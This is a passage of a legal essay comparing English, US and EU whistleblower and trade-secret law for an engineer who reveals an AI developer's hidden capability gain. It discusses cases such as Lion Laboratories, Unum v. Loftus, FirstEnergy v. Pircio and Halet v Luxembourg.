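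The word "likely" in the Act raises another difficulty. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about future breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as meaning more probable than not. Few engineers could say that a catastrophe was more probable than not. The statute, however, refers to health or safety being likely to be *endangered*, and a person can be in danger without being likely to come to harm. On that reading, which seems to me more natural, a reasonable belief that internal use of the model probably exposes people to a serious risk would be enough. I know of no decision applying this reading to AI.

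If there is no iniquity, the engineer's best authority for publishing is *Lion Laboratories*. In that case and the engineer's, a company knows something about its own technology that outsiders cannot discover, and people make important decisions without that knowledge. The harm to the company also looks modest if the engineer publishes the size of the gain but not the method. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures of this kind about themselves, so another developer would struggle to argue that such a disclosure would be ruinous.

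The main difference is that the Intoximeter documents pointed to a specific fault in a device that courts were already using to convict people, and anyone who read them could see what needed to happen next. A statement that researchers now work twice as fast does not identify a fault, a victim or a decision that someone should reverse. It may still be very important if it means that governments have much less time to prepare than they think. But a judge could reach that conclusion only by accepting a contested forecast, which the Court of Appeal did not have to do in 1984.

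So secrecy about a capability gain probably does not meet the *Lion Laboratories* standard by itself, but it could if the gain undermined something the public was relying on. Suppose the company had given officials an accurate safety assessment of an earlier model, and they were still treating it as a description of what the company was running. Even if the company had told no lie and broken no rule, the officials would be relying on a measurement that the engineer knew to be wrong, much as the police were in *Lion Laboratories*. If the officials did nothing after a confidential warning, the engineer would have a respectable argument for going to the press.

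## The immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act

English courts decide after the event whether a disclosure served the public interest, whereas US federal law lets some whistleblowers know more definitely in advance whether they are protected. Congress added section 1833(b) to title 18 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It exempts a person from liability under any trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who meets these conditions does not have to persuade a judge that the public interest favours disclosure, but does have to suspect that someone has broken a law, which the English courts stopped requiring in *Lion Laboratories*.

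### The law before 2016

Until 2016, companies mostly sued over trade secrets under state law, and a whistleblower who wanted an exception had to find one in the case law. The usual starting point was the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), which summarizes that case law. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow Restatements but do not have to.

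Comment c to section 40, in the text on WIPO Lex, says that people who disclose a trade secret are usually trying to profit from it, and that the scope of liability for other disclosures is unclear. A former employee who publishes secrets in revenge for being fired is liable. But when a disclosure involves freedom of expression or another significant public interest, a court may recognise a *privilege*, meaning a legal permission to do what would otherwise be wrongful. The privilege depends on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person obtained the secret. The comment says it is likely to apply to information relevant to public health or safety, a crime or tort, or "other matters of substantial public concern".

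Read literally, the privilege in the comment is wider than anything in English law. The speed of AI progress is surely a matter of substantial public concern, and the comment does not limit the privilege to disclosures made to officials, so it could cover the example engineer in all six combinations. But the comment is only a prediction of what courts would do. Varadarajan (2014) argued that trade secret law made no allowance for a departing employee who disclosed public health risks. An employee deciding whether to speak would have been unwise to rely on the comment.

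Federal criminal law had a clearer but narrower exception. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the criminal prohibitions did not cover reporting a suspected violation of law to a government body with lawful authority over that violation. The exception did not stop a company from suing under state law.

### Menell's safe harbour

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, thought this uncertainty was itself the problem. Companies need confidentiality agreements to protect their secrets, but these agreements also discourage the people best placed to report crimes from reporting them. In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), he proposed replacing the vague privilege with a safe harbour for disclosures to a "trusted intermediary". Government officials have legal duties to protect trade secrets, and attorneys have professional duties of confidentiality.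 If the whistleblower tells only them, the government can enforce the law without competitors learning the secret.

This approach avoids most of the balancing that English judges do. Menell also recommended that confidentiality agreements prominently mention the safe harbour, because employees can't use a protection they don't know about.

An early draft of the article reached congressional staff in time to influence the bill. Senators Leahy and Grassley turned the proposal into statutory language in an amendment, *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret*, which the Senate Judiciary Committee backed unanimously in January 2016. An active opponent of the wider Act still called the provision "narrow, but potentially useful" in Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016).

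Menell acknowledged that his design works badly when the intermediary is not trustworthy. A hidden capability gain presents a different difficulty, because even a trustworthy official may have no law to enforce.

### What the statute requires

The immunity covers "an individual", which ordinarily means a human being. That person does not have to be an employee. An outside evaluation organisation that passed on a developer's secrets probably could not claim the immunity itself, although its staff could.

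The disclosure must be "in confidence", which the statute does not define. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, a California case from 2018, an employee said she had taken documents to report her employer to the state board that licenses contractors. The court refused to dismiss the employer's claim, partly because nothing before it showed whether she had made her complaints in confidence. *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (Taylor and Stein, 2019), a guide for employers, recommends testing this element along with all the others. The engineer should therefore mark a report as confidential and avoid any complaint procedure that publishes what it receives.

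The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local official. The disclosure may reach the official "directly or indirectly", so a lawyer can pass it on. Congress dropped the old requirement that the government body have authority over the suspected violation, so an American engineer does not lose the immunity by reporting to the wrong agency. English law is less protective here, because Scott J limited disclosures in *Re a Company's Application* to matters within each regulator's province. But the US immunity does not extend to disclosures to foreign officials, so it would not cover an engineer in California who told Britain's AI Security Institute.

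The purpose must be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Because the violation need only be "suspected", the engineer can be wrong about it. The statute does not require the suspicion to be reasonable, although a judge would presumably want to see some facts behind it. "Law" is also unqualified, so it should include state and federal law, both civil and criminal. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* notes a case in which the suspected violation was employment discrimination, so the violation need not be fraud or relate to the trade secret's subject.

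The immunity covers "investigating" a suspected violation, so an engineer who only suspects that the company's silence is illegal can show the secret to an attorney and ask. The consultation should still be immune if the attorney answers that no law requires the company to disclose the secret. A later report to an official would be much harder to defend, because the engineer would no longer suspect a violation.

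A separate part of the provision covers disclosing a trade secret in a complaint or other document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. This part does not mention a suspected violation. If the company sued over a disclosure, for instance, the engineer could describe the capability gain in a sealed defence without becoming liable for doing so. That would help with the litigation, but the filing would not inform the public because sealed documents are kept off the public record.

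Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information. They can do so by referring to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does not give an employee this notice cannot recover increased damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal Act. The penalty is mild, because the employer can still obtain an injunction and ordinary damages. The engineer has the immunity whether or not the company gave notice.

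### Who has to prove it

The first court to apply the provision made it much less useful than Menell had intended. Timothy Loftus had worked for Unum, a large insurer, since 1985 and was a director in its disability insurance business. In September 2016 one of Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Over the next eight days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes, a briefcase and shopping bags that appeared to contain documents. He also took his company laptop. He gave the documents to his attorney, who kept copies and did not return them. Unum sued for misappropriation of trade secrets and for *conversion*, the wrongful taking or keeping of another person's property.

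In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Loftus asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claims because he had disclosed the documents only to an attorney. Judge Hillman refused. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which Loftus had to establish. At that early stage the judge could consider little beyond Unum's own complaint, which did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether the attorney had received all of them, or whether Loftus had another use for them. It was also unclear what violation Loftus suspected.

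The judge also ordered Loftus and his attorney to hand all the documents to the court by the next day, destroy their copies and give nothing to any third party without permission. They had to state under oath whether anyone else had received the documents. The judge acknowledged the public interest in whistleblowing, but pointed out that Loftus had not filed a whistleblower lawsuit.

Menell criticized the decision a few weeks later in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). He argued that an immunity should end a case before it properly starts, like a police officer's qualified immunity, which the Supreme Court has called an immunity from suit rather than a "mere defense". Otherwise any company could put whistleblowers through expensive litigation just by questioning their motives. Menell thought it especially wrong to hold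 it against Loftus that he had not filed a lawsuit, because nearly all whistleblower cases begin with a private consultation. Under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, the complaint stays sealed while the government investigates. He also thought that the order not to share documents could obstruct such an investigation and tip off the company.

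He proposed instead that an employee swear that the disclosure went only to an attorney or official, and solely for a permitted purpose. The employer would then need concrete evidence to the contrary before the case could continue.

I find Menell more persuasive on the purpose of the provision than on its wording. Under the statute, an individual shall not be "held" liable, which is not quite the same as a ban on suing them, and courts routinely treat immunities as affirmative defences. The seizure of the documents is a separate matter, because the judge based that order only on conversion. Menell replied that the conversion claim should have been dismissed along with the trade secret claims, because those gave the federal court jurisdiction. But the judge noted that a federal court may choose to keep a state claim after dismissing the federal one, and Unum could have sued in state court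 anyway. Still, if whistleblowers can use the immunity only after months of disclosure and argument, many will run out of money first.

Several later courts also refused to dismiss trade secret claims. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), a Pennsylvania court let the claim continue because it could not tell from the pleadings whether a dismissed employee had given the documents to his attorney or had taken them to investigate anything unlawful. Mondaq describes *Argos v. Young*, in which an employee's attorney had filed a whistleblower action. The court still let the trade secret claim continue because the company alleged that much of what the employee took was unrelated to that action.

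The immunity first succeeded in *Christian v. Lannett*, a Pennsylvania decision from March 2018, as Seyfarth Shaw (2018) reported, but the case is a weak precedent. A former employee suing for discrimination handed over 22,000 pages of her employer's documents during the litigation, and the employer claimed that this was misappropriation. She had taken the documents before the Act existed, so the court considered only the later disclosure, which a court order had required.

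These outcomes depended heavily on who described the facts first. Unum and 1-800 Remodel sued before their employees did, and neither company had reason to write a complaint that proved the employee's immunity. Taylor and Stein advise employers to act quickly for this reason. Foley & Lardner suggests that Loftus might have done better to file an answer with his own account before asking for judgment.

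### *FirstEnergy v. Pircio*

The most helpful decision for whistleblowers is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, which provided outside audit services to the energy company FirstEnergy. In the summer of 2020, prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives in a corruption scandal that involved a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files, allegedly after Clearsulting dismissed him, and gave them to a lawyer. The lawyer passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

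Judge Calabrese dismissed the federal and state trade secret claims without waiting for evidence. He agreed that immunity is an affirmative defence, but found that the companies' own complaint established it. They had attached a letter from Pircio's lawyer, which stated that only the lawyer and government officials had received the material. The companies said that they might later uncover another motive, but the judge rejected this as speculation.

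He also read "solely" as not requiring Pircio's motives to be entirely pure, given that nobody alleged he had disclosed the files more widely than the statute allows. On this reading, an engineer could resent the company, hope for a government reward or want AI development to slow down, and still be immune. Requiring pure motives would be odd, since Congress wrote the immunity with reward programmes in mind and many whistleblowers have mixed motives.

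The immunity covers only the protected disclosure. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah court accepted that it covered disclosure to a lawyer and the Department of Justice, but not the alleged use of the same secrets to solicit patients and encourage malpractice claims. An engineer who told an official and then a journalist would probably be immune for the first disclosure but not the second. The company could also cite the second disclosure to argue that the first was not made solely to report a violation.

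The result in *Pircio* may be hard to repeat. Companies that have read the decision can avoid attaching the whistleblower's letter to their complaints, and a judge in another district might then follow *Unum*. All these rulings come from trial courts, so none binds other judges.

### Taking documents

Section 1833(b) gives immunity for "disclosure", but misappropriation also includes acquiring a secret by improper means. Except where it expressly provides otherwise, the section does not excuse acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Taylor and Stein concluded from this that a whistleblower could be immune for passing on a document but still liable for how they obtained it.

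The companies made the same argument against Pircio, who had allegedly opened files unrelated to his work, but the judge rejected it. The Act's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, but does not list exceeding one's authorised access. The judge thought it would make little sense for Congress to protect the disclosure but punish the acquisition that made it possible. He read the sentence about unlawful access as preserving claims under other statutes, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

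The hacking claim also failed, because Pircio had misused access he already had. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of the hacking statute three months later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. An engineer who copies evaluation results from a system they use every day is therefore much safer from a hacking claim than one who borrows a colleague's password.

The more serious risk is a claim for conversion, which is not a trade secret claim. The order in *Unum* shows that a company can use such a claim to recover its documents while the immunity is still in dispute. Federal law also allows a company, in extraordinary circumstances, to ask a judge to seize property without warning the person who holds it. As in England, it is safer to describe the records than to take them. If a description is not enough, *Argos* suggests that it is safer to take only what bears on the suspected violation.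 For the engineer, that might be one internal evaluation that contradicts a public statement.

### Claims for breach of contract

Because the immunity refers only to trade secret law, a company might concede it and sue on the confidentiality agreement alone. Judge Calabrese did not allow that in *Pircio*. Clearsulting's employment agreement included the immunity provision, as the notice rule encourages, and he held that the company could not sue for breach of contract over conduct that the provision protected. This could help many employees, because most confidentiality agreements now contain similar language. But a notice that repeats the statute rules out liability only *under trade secret law*, and a judge who reads it literally could decide that it does not cover contract claims. Pircio also still faced legal risk after his victory, because the companies could bring their other contract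 and state law claims in the Ohio courts.

The employee can also argue from public policy. In May 2016, two days before the Act took effect, an Illinois federal court dismissed a company's counterclaim against a former employee who had disclosed patient information in a False Claims Act case. Crowell & Moring's *Whistleblower Rebuffs Counterclaim for Disclosing Confidential Information* (2016) reports that the court relied on the public policy of protecting whistleblowers. The firm expected such disputes to continue until courts settled which documents a whistleblower may take. An engineer who reports a suspected violation to an official probably has a good defense to a contract claim on one or both of these grounds, but that defense is less certain than the one against a trade secret claim.

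### The press and the First Amendment

The immunity deliberately excludes disclosures to journalists. A reporter has no legal duty to keep the company's secret and usually intends to publish it, so the reasoning behind the trusted intermediary does not apply. The words "directly or indirectly" do not change this, because an article that alerts a regulator reaches an official indirectly but not in confidence.

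Public policy is unlikely to fill this gap. Joshua Callington audited working conditions for UL, which checks whether businesses and their suppliers meet social standards. He was a named source for a December 2023 *New York Times* article about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to himself and given an unknown number to the newspaper. It sued him for misappropriation and breach of contract, among other claims. Callington asked the court to strike out the complaint under an Oregon law against lawsuits that suppress speech on public issues.

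In August 2025 the judge agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest. But according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), she found no public policy that protected him from liability for giving confidential information to the newspaper. She contrasted this with disclosures to government authorities or in official proceedings, where whistleblowers have some protection. The number of documents probably hurt his case. But the article concerned child labour, which is illegal. An engineer who told a newspaper about a lawful capability gain would have a considerably weaker case.

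The newspaper has much stronger protection than its source. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, courts very rarely allow a *prior restraint*, an order that stops someone from publishing. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), Robert Lane ran a website about Ford and had received internal documents from its employees, including plans for future products. He knew that the employees owed Ford a duty of confidence. A federal judge in Michigan accepted that Ford had evidence of a trade secret violation but refused to stop Lane from publishing, because Ford's commercial interest did not justify a prior restraint against someone who had no confidentiality agreement with the company or other special duty to it.

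It is less clear whether a publisher might have to pay damages afterwards. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call about a public dispute and had played no part in the recording. The Court expressly left open whether the same would hold for trade secrets. Two years later, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the California Supreme Court held that an injunction against posting secret decryption technology online could be constitutional, partly because the technical details were not themselves a matter of public concern. On that reasoning, a newspaper would have a stronger defence if it printed the size of a capability gain than if it printed the training method.

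None of this protects the engineer, who has signed the kind of agreement that was missing in *Lane*. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment did not excuse newspapers from paying damages for breaking a promise of anonymity to a source, because the law of promises applies to everyone and enforces only obligations that people have chosen to accept. An employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality can hardly expect better treatment than a newspaper. The public might therefore learn of the gain while the person who revealed it is held liable. The company would also have more reason to pursue the source because it would struggle to stop the newspaper.

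### The example engineer in the United States

These estimates again assume that the engineer describes the gain without taking documents.

| | Immunity under section 1833(b) | Other protection from a trade secret claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (silence, no law broken), to a regulator | No, unless the engineer actually suspects a violation | Weak |
| **Version 1**, to a journalist | No | Very weak |
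| **Version 2** (false statement or missing report), to a regulator | Yes | Hardly needed |
| **Version 2**, to a journalist | No | Possible under the Restatement privilege, but uncertain |
| **Version 3** (no law broken, reasonable belief in danger), to a regulator | No, unless the danger also suggests a violation | Arguable under the Restatement privilege |
| **Version 3**, to a journalist | No | Possible, but difficult |

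Version 2 is the case Congress had in mind. If the company has misled investors about its models, or failed to make a report that California's SB 53 requires, the engineer can take the evidence to an official or an attorney and be immune from trade secret liability. The capability gain need not be unlawful itself, as long as it is evidence of the violation. It would be evidence if, for example, the company had announced that its internal models were no stronger than its public ones.

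The immunity therefore covers reporting a hidden capability gain only where some other law makes the concealment unlawful. Its scope can change when those other laws change, without any amendment to section 1833(b). If a state requires developers to report something about their internal models, an engineer who suspects a breach of that duty gains federal immunity for reporting it, even against trade secret claims under another state's law. Once the state repeals the duty, the immunity no longer covers reports that a developer stayed silent after the repeal.

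In version 1 the engineer has very little legal protection. The statute protects reports of suspected violations, so an honest mistake about the law might be enough, but an engineer who knows that the silence is lawful cannot claim to suspect a violation. The best remaining argument is the Restatement's reference to matters of substantial public concern. No statute abolished the Restatement privilege, so the engineer could raise it at least against a state claim. *Callington* was a ruling about contracts, but it suggests that judges now look to the whistleblower statutes to decide which disclosures public policy protects, and those statutes do not cover this one.

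US law compares worst with English law in version 3. *Malone* and *Edgell* both support a confidential warning about a danger that involves no wrongdoing, whereas section 1833(b) does not cover danger as such. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it does not make a risk a violation of law. An attorney would therefore look for a violation connected to the danger. For example, if the engineer has watched the monitoring system miss something serious, the attorney would check whether the company has told customers or the government that the system works. If it has, the case may fall under version 2.

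If no violation turns up, the Restatement privilege is more plausible here than in version 1, because the comment mentions public health and safety. The company would also find it hard to prove much loss from a report that an official kept confidential, and it might not want a public trial about whether its model was dangerous. These points suggest that a lawsuit is unlikely or would recover little, but they don't amount to immunity, and the company could still rely on the confidentiality agreement.

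An engineer who discloses a trade secret to a journalist has no immunity under section 1833(b), even if officials ignored an earlier confidential report. English law makes more allowance for someone who has tried the official route first.

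## The exceptions in the EU Trade Secrets Directive

Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive lists four situations in which a court must reject a company's trade secret claim. The two most important apply whether the information went to an official or a newspaper, whereas the US immunity depends mainly on who receives it. However, a European engineer will find it harder to know in advance whether an exception applies, because that depends on how a judge interprets terms like "misconduct" and "general public interest".

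### The four exceptions

Under Article 5 of the European Union's directive, a court must dismiss the claim if the person acquired, used or disclosed the secret for one of these reasons:

- to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided that the person acted to protect the general public interest
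- as a worker, to tell workers' representatives something they needed to know to carry out their functions
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

The exceptions cover acquiring a secret as well as disclosing it. An engineer who copied an internal evaluation to reveal wrongdoing could therefore rely on Article 5 for the copying, which the US immunity does not clearly allow. But Article 5 blocks only the remedies that the directive provides. The company could still dismiss the engineer or sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement, though a judge who had found the disclosure justified would probably be reluctant to enforce the agreement against it.

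The exception for workers' representatives may be more useful to the engineer than it looks. In Germany, an employer must inform the works council, which employees elect to represent them, about staff planning and about plans to use AI in work processes. A model that doubles the speed of research is plainly relevant to both. An engineer could argue that the council needed to know about the gain, even in version 1, where the company has broken no law. The information would probably go no further than the council, because German law forbids its members to disclose trade secrets (Hoeren, 2018, *The EU Directive on the Protection of Trade Secrets*).

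Under the last exception, the engineer would have to point to an interest that other law recognises and that the disclosure protected. A general wish to know how fast AI is advancing is probably not such an interest.

### How Parliament widened the text

The European Commission's first proposal, in November 2013, was narrower. It excused someone who revealed "an applicant's misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", with "applicant" meaning the company that sued. The disclosure had to be necessary to reveal the misconduct, and the person had to have acted in the public interest. The free-expression exception covered only "legitimate use" of that right.

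According to Abazi (2016), in *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Protection in the European Union*, the European Parliament made a concerted push for better exceptions, which led to a compromise in December 2015. The new text dropped the necessity condition. It also removed the word "applicant's", so the misconduct can now be by someone other than the applicant, and it expressly mentioned the media. Parliament approved the text in April 2016 with 503 votes in favour, and the member states' governments approved it in May.

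German industry thought the compromise went too far. *Trade secrets* (2016), issued jointly by the industry federation BDI and the employers' association BDA, called the protection of informants "unduly strong" and Article 5's basic approach dubious. By then the two associations did not expect to change the text, and they promised to follow how member states put it into national law.

Journalists' and workers' groups thought the exception was too uncertain to rely on. The European Federation of Journalists' *Adoption of the EU Directive on trade secrets* describes a workshop where Ralph Nack, a German patent lawyer, asked what would happen if only some of the leaked material revealed wrongdoing. He thought having to prove the public interest would put people off. Martin Jefflén, president of Eurocadres, which represents professionals and managers, welcomed the improvements but said the exception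 amounted to no protection, because the phrase "general public interest" was so general that whistleblowers were likely to end up in court. A Commission official replied that member states could go further in their own laws.

Abazi was most worried about the burden of proof. The whistleblower apparently has to prove both the misconduct and that the disclosure served the public interest, whereas international standards generally put the burden on the company. Hoeren suggests a compromise in which the company would have to disprove the allegation and the whistleblower would have to prove only the purpose of the disclosure. Article 5 does not settle who bears the burden, and an individual engineer would find it much harder than the company to produce evidence about the company's models.

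### Misconduct, purpose and good faith

Article 5 lists misconduct and wrongdoing separately from illegal activity. If those two words covered only breaches of law, they would be redundant, and courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. So misconduct probably includes some lawful behaviour. But the directive does not define it, and Hoeren finds the boundaries between the three terms unclear. He also doubts whether a trivial breach would qualify for the exception.

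Abazi read the exception more narrowly. To her, it seemed to leave out lawful practices that still deserve public attention, such as the offshore companies in the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of a law firm's documents. It also seemed to leave out wrongdoing that a person only expects to happen. Both gaps would matter to the example engineer, whose company may have broken no law and who may mainly fear a future accident.

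The person must also have acted "for the purpose of protecting the general public interest". Hoeren says it is unclear whether this refers to what the person intended or what the disclosure would objectively achieve. On the first reading, an engineer who resented the company might lose the exception even if the public badly needed the information. On the second, only the value of the information would matter. An engineer would be wise to prepare for both, for example by writing down the reasons for the disclosure beforehand and refusing any payment.

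Recital 20, in the directive's preamble, contains two relevant passages. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Under the first passage, trade secret protection should give way where disclosure serves the public interest, insofar as it reveals "directly relevant" misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. In *Trade Secrets and the Right to Information*, Sandeen and Mylly (2020) think this comes very close to restoring the necessity condition that Parliament had removed. The member states' governments seem to have thought so too. When they approved the directive, they said national authorities would decide whether a disclosure had been necessary, according to Standeford (2016) in *EU Council Green-Lights Trade Secrets Directive*.

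The second passage lets a court apply an exception to someone who was mistaken, if they had "every reason to believe in good faith" that their conduct met the directive's criteria. This could help an engineer who had solid evidence that a statement was false, even if the statement later turned out to be true. It would help less with a mistake about what counts as misconduct, because few people could say that they had *every* reason to believe in one reading of such an unclear word. Courts may also decline to excuse the mistake.

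### Germany and Finland

Each member state must implement Article 5 in its own law, so the wording a court applies depends on where the company sues. According to Sandeen and Mylly, member states may not narrow the exceptions, but national laws still differ in ways that would matter to the engineer.

Germany missed the June 2018 deadline for transposing the Directive by more than ten months. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2016/943* (2018), treated the exceptions as grounds that could justify an infringement and required a whistleblower to have intended to protect the public interest. The opposition party Die Linke asked for a parliamentary hearing and afterwards wrote in *Presse, Arbeitnehmervertretung und Whistleblower im Geschäftsgeheimnisgesetz schützen* (2019) that most of the experts had serious misgivings. The party also warned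 that the bill would intimidate works councils and journalists in their everyday work.

The German parliament changed both points. Under section 5 of the final Act, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2019), Germany's official gazette, a disclosure that meets an exception is not an infringement. The Act also replaced the test of the whistleblower's intention with an objective test of whether the disclosure is *suitable* for protecting the general public interest. A German engineer with mixed motives is therefore in a better position than one in a country that copied the directive's wording. Section 5 also covers any disclosure made to protect a legitimate interest, with free expression, whistleblowing and contact with workers' representatives listed only as examples.

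The German provision refers to "professional or other misconduct" as well as unlawful acts. In the notes to its bill, the government explained that this could include unethical conduct that broke no law. Its examples were company activities abroad that are legal there but the public may regard as misconduct, such as child labour or production that damages health or the environment. It added that people often regard systematic and dishonest tax avoidance as unethical. The notes do not bind judges, but they are some of the best evidence in the EU that a legislature meant to cover lawful behaviour.

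German law favours whistleblowers in two further ways. Unlike the directive, the Act treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has a legitimate interest in keeping it secret. Brockhaus argues that secrets about illegal conduct therefore get no protection. This might not help the engineer much, because even a company that has lied about its models may have a legitimate interest in hiding their capabilities from competitors. Brockhaus also explains that a disclosure covered by the section 5 exceptions is not a crime under section 23 of the Act, so the exceptions protect against prosecution as well as lawsuits.

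By contrast, Sandeen and Mylly report that the Finnish government's bill allowed people to disclose trade secrets only to the extent necessary to reveal the misconduct. That fits recital 20 but is hard to reconcile with Parliament's decision to delete the same condition. A Finnish court could ask why the engineer had to give the exact size of the gain, or why a confidential report would not have been enough. A German court could ask similar questions when deciding whether a disclosure was suitable, but the wording of the German Act provides less support for them.

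No leading judgment from either country appears to settle whether a company's lawful silence can be misconduct.

### *Halet v Luxembourg*

The best guidance on lawful conduct comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). The court is not an EU institution, but the human rights convention it enforces binds every EU state. The EU Charter's right to free expression must also be at least as broad as the one in Article 10 of the convention. Sandeen and Mylly therefore consider the court's judgments highly relevant to Article 5 of the directive.

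Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which negotiated very favourable tax agreements with the authorities for multinational companies. In 2010 an auditor, Antoine Deltour, copied 45,000 pages of PwC's documents the day before he left the firm. He later gave them to a journalist, who used them in a French television programme in May 2012. Halet saw the programme and contacted the journalist. Between October and December he handed over fourteen tax returns, from companies he thought viewers would recognise, and two covering letters. A second programme used some of the returns, and in November 2014 an international group of journalists published the whole collection, which became known as LuxLeaks.

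PwC traced the sixteen documents to Halet and dismissed him. In a settlement, it limited its claim to one euro but obtained permission to register a €10 million mortgage over his assets. A Luxembourg court then convicted him of theft, breach of professional secrecy and other offences, and gave him a suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine.

The appeal court reduced Halet's sentence to a fine. The judges accepted that he had acted in good faith, that the documents were genuine and that going to the media had been the only realistic way to raise the alarm. They also accepted that a whistleblower need not expose anything illegal. But they thought the tax returns he disclosed added nothing essential or new to what Deltour had already revealed, so the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest. Deltour was acquitted of giving his documents to the journalist. In 2021 a smaller panel of the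 European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Halet's rights. According to ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)*, the panel accepted that the conviction served the legitimate aims of protecting confidential information and the employer's reputation.

The Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, reversed that result in February 2023 by twelve votes to five. It applied six criteria from *Guja v Moldova*, a 2008 case about a press officer in the prosecutor general's office who gave a newspaper letters that suggested political interference.

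The first criterion is the channel the employee used to report. Employees should normally report internally, and go to the public only as a last resort. But PwC's tax work was legal and part of its ordinary business, so complaining to his managers would have been pointless for Halet. The court held that in such cases an employee may go directly to an outside body, including the media where necessary.

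Halet easily met the requirements of authenticity and good faith. An employee must check the information as carefully as circumstances allow, but does not lose protection just because it later proves wrong. Acting out of a personal grudge or in the hope of profit weakens the employee's claim to protection.

The fourth criterion, the public interest in the information, is the most important for AI. The judges held that this interest is strongest when the information reveals unlawful conduct. It is weaker, but can still be enough, when the conduct is lawful but "reprehensible", and here they cited *Heinisch v Germany*, in which a nurse had exposed staff shortages at a state-owned care company. It is weakest when the information only adds to a debate about whether something harms the public. The judges described this last category in terms of how public authorities work, but added that information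 about private companies may sometimes also be of public interest.

They also rejected the requirement that the information be new. A public debate can last for years, and sometimes several people have to raise the alarm before anyone acts. Tax structures are hard for most people to follow, but anyone who pays tax can understand a tax return, especially that of a famous company. Halet's documents therefore helped the public form an opinion on a technical subject.

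The court then weighed the public interest in the disclosure against the harm it caused. In *Guja*, the court had considered only the harm to the employer, but the Grand Chamber included every harmful effect: the damage to PwC's reputation, the harm to its clients, and the harm to the public interest in preventing theft and maintaining professional secrecy. PwC had a difficult year, but its turnover and workforce later grew. The judges concluded that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed these harms combined. The last criterion is the severity of the penalty. The €1,000 fine was small, but the judges thought that a criminal conviction on top of a dismissal would discourage other whistleblowers, and found the conviction disproportionate. Luxembourg had to pay Halet €15,000 in compensation and €40,000 in costs.

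Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Halet v. Luxembourg*, called the judgment highly protective of whistleblowers. Four of the dissenting judges thought it was too vague to guide whistleblowers. They complained that almost anything could fall into the category of information that sparks a debate, even the health of a political leader. They thought the court had not needed that category, because the tax practices belonged in the category of reprehensible conduct.

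That criticism seems fair. *Halet* firmly establishes that people may sometimes reveal lawful conduct, but it is much less clear that an engineer may reveal a private company's secret just because the public is debating the subject.

### Is lawful silence misconduct?

Suppose the engineer reveals the gain in version 1 and the company sues. The engineer's lawyer would start with Article 5, whose wording separates misconduct from illegality, and the German examples of legal but unethical business. The lawyer could then point out that Anthropic and OpenAI, by publishing their own figures, have treated the speed of AI research as something outsiders should know. A company that hides a doubling of its research speed leaves governments to plan using information it knows is out of date. On this view, the company resembles PwC's clients, who followed the law while other people bore the costs.

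The company's lawyer would reply that every trade secret involves silence. If silence about an important subject were misconduct, the exception would remove protection from many of the most valuable secrets, because these are often the most important. Article 5 protects someone who *reveals* misconduct, so there must be some misconduct besides the secrecy itself, and making a better model is an AI developer's ordinary business. The tax practices in *Halet* moved profits out of reach of particular governments, whereas nobody can yet identify anyone harmed by the faster research. The lawyer would add that if legislators have decided which facts developers must report, a judge should hesitate to add another.

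The company has the better argument if it has done nothing more than stay silent. An industry practice that two companies adopted in late 2026 is too recent to make other companies' silence unethical, and wanting a company to be more open is not evidence of misconduct.

But the engineer may also know that the company publicly promised to announce large gains and then quietly broke its promise, or that it let officials keep relying on a safety assessment that the new model had made obsolete. The company may even have kept the model internal *in order to* avoid a reporting duty that would apply on release, which would resemble the systematic tax avoidance in the German notes. None of these is necessarily illegal, but a judge could reasonably call any of them misconduct. An engineer in version 1 should therefore consider what the company has said and who has relied on it, as well as how large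 the gain is.

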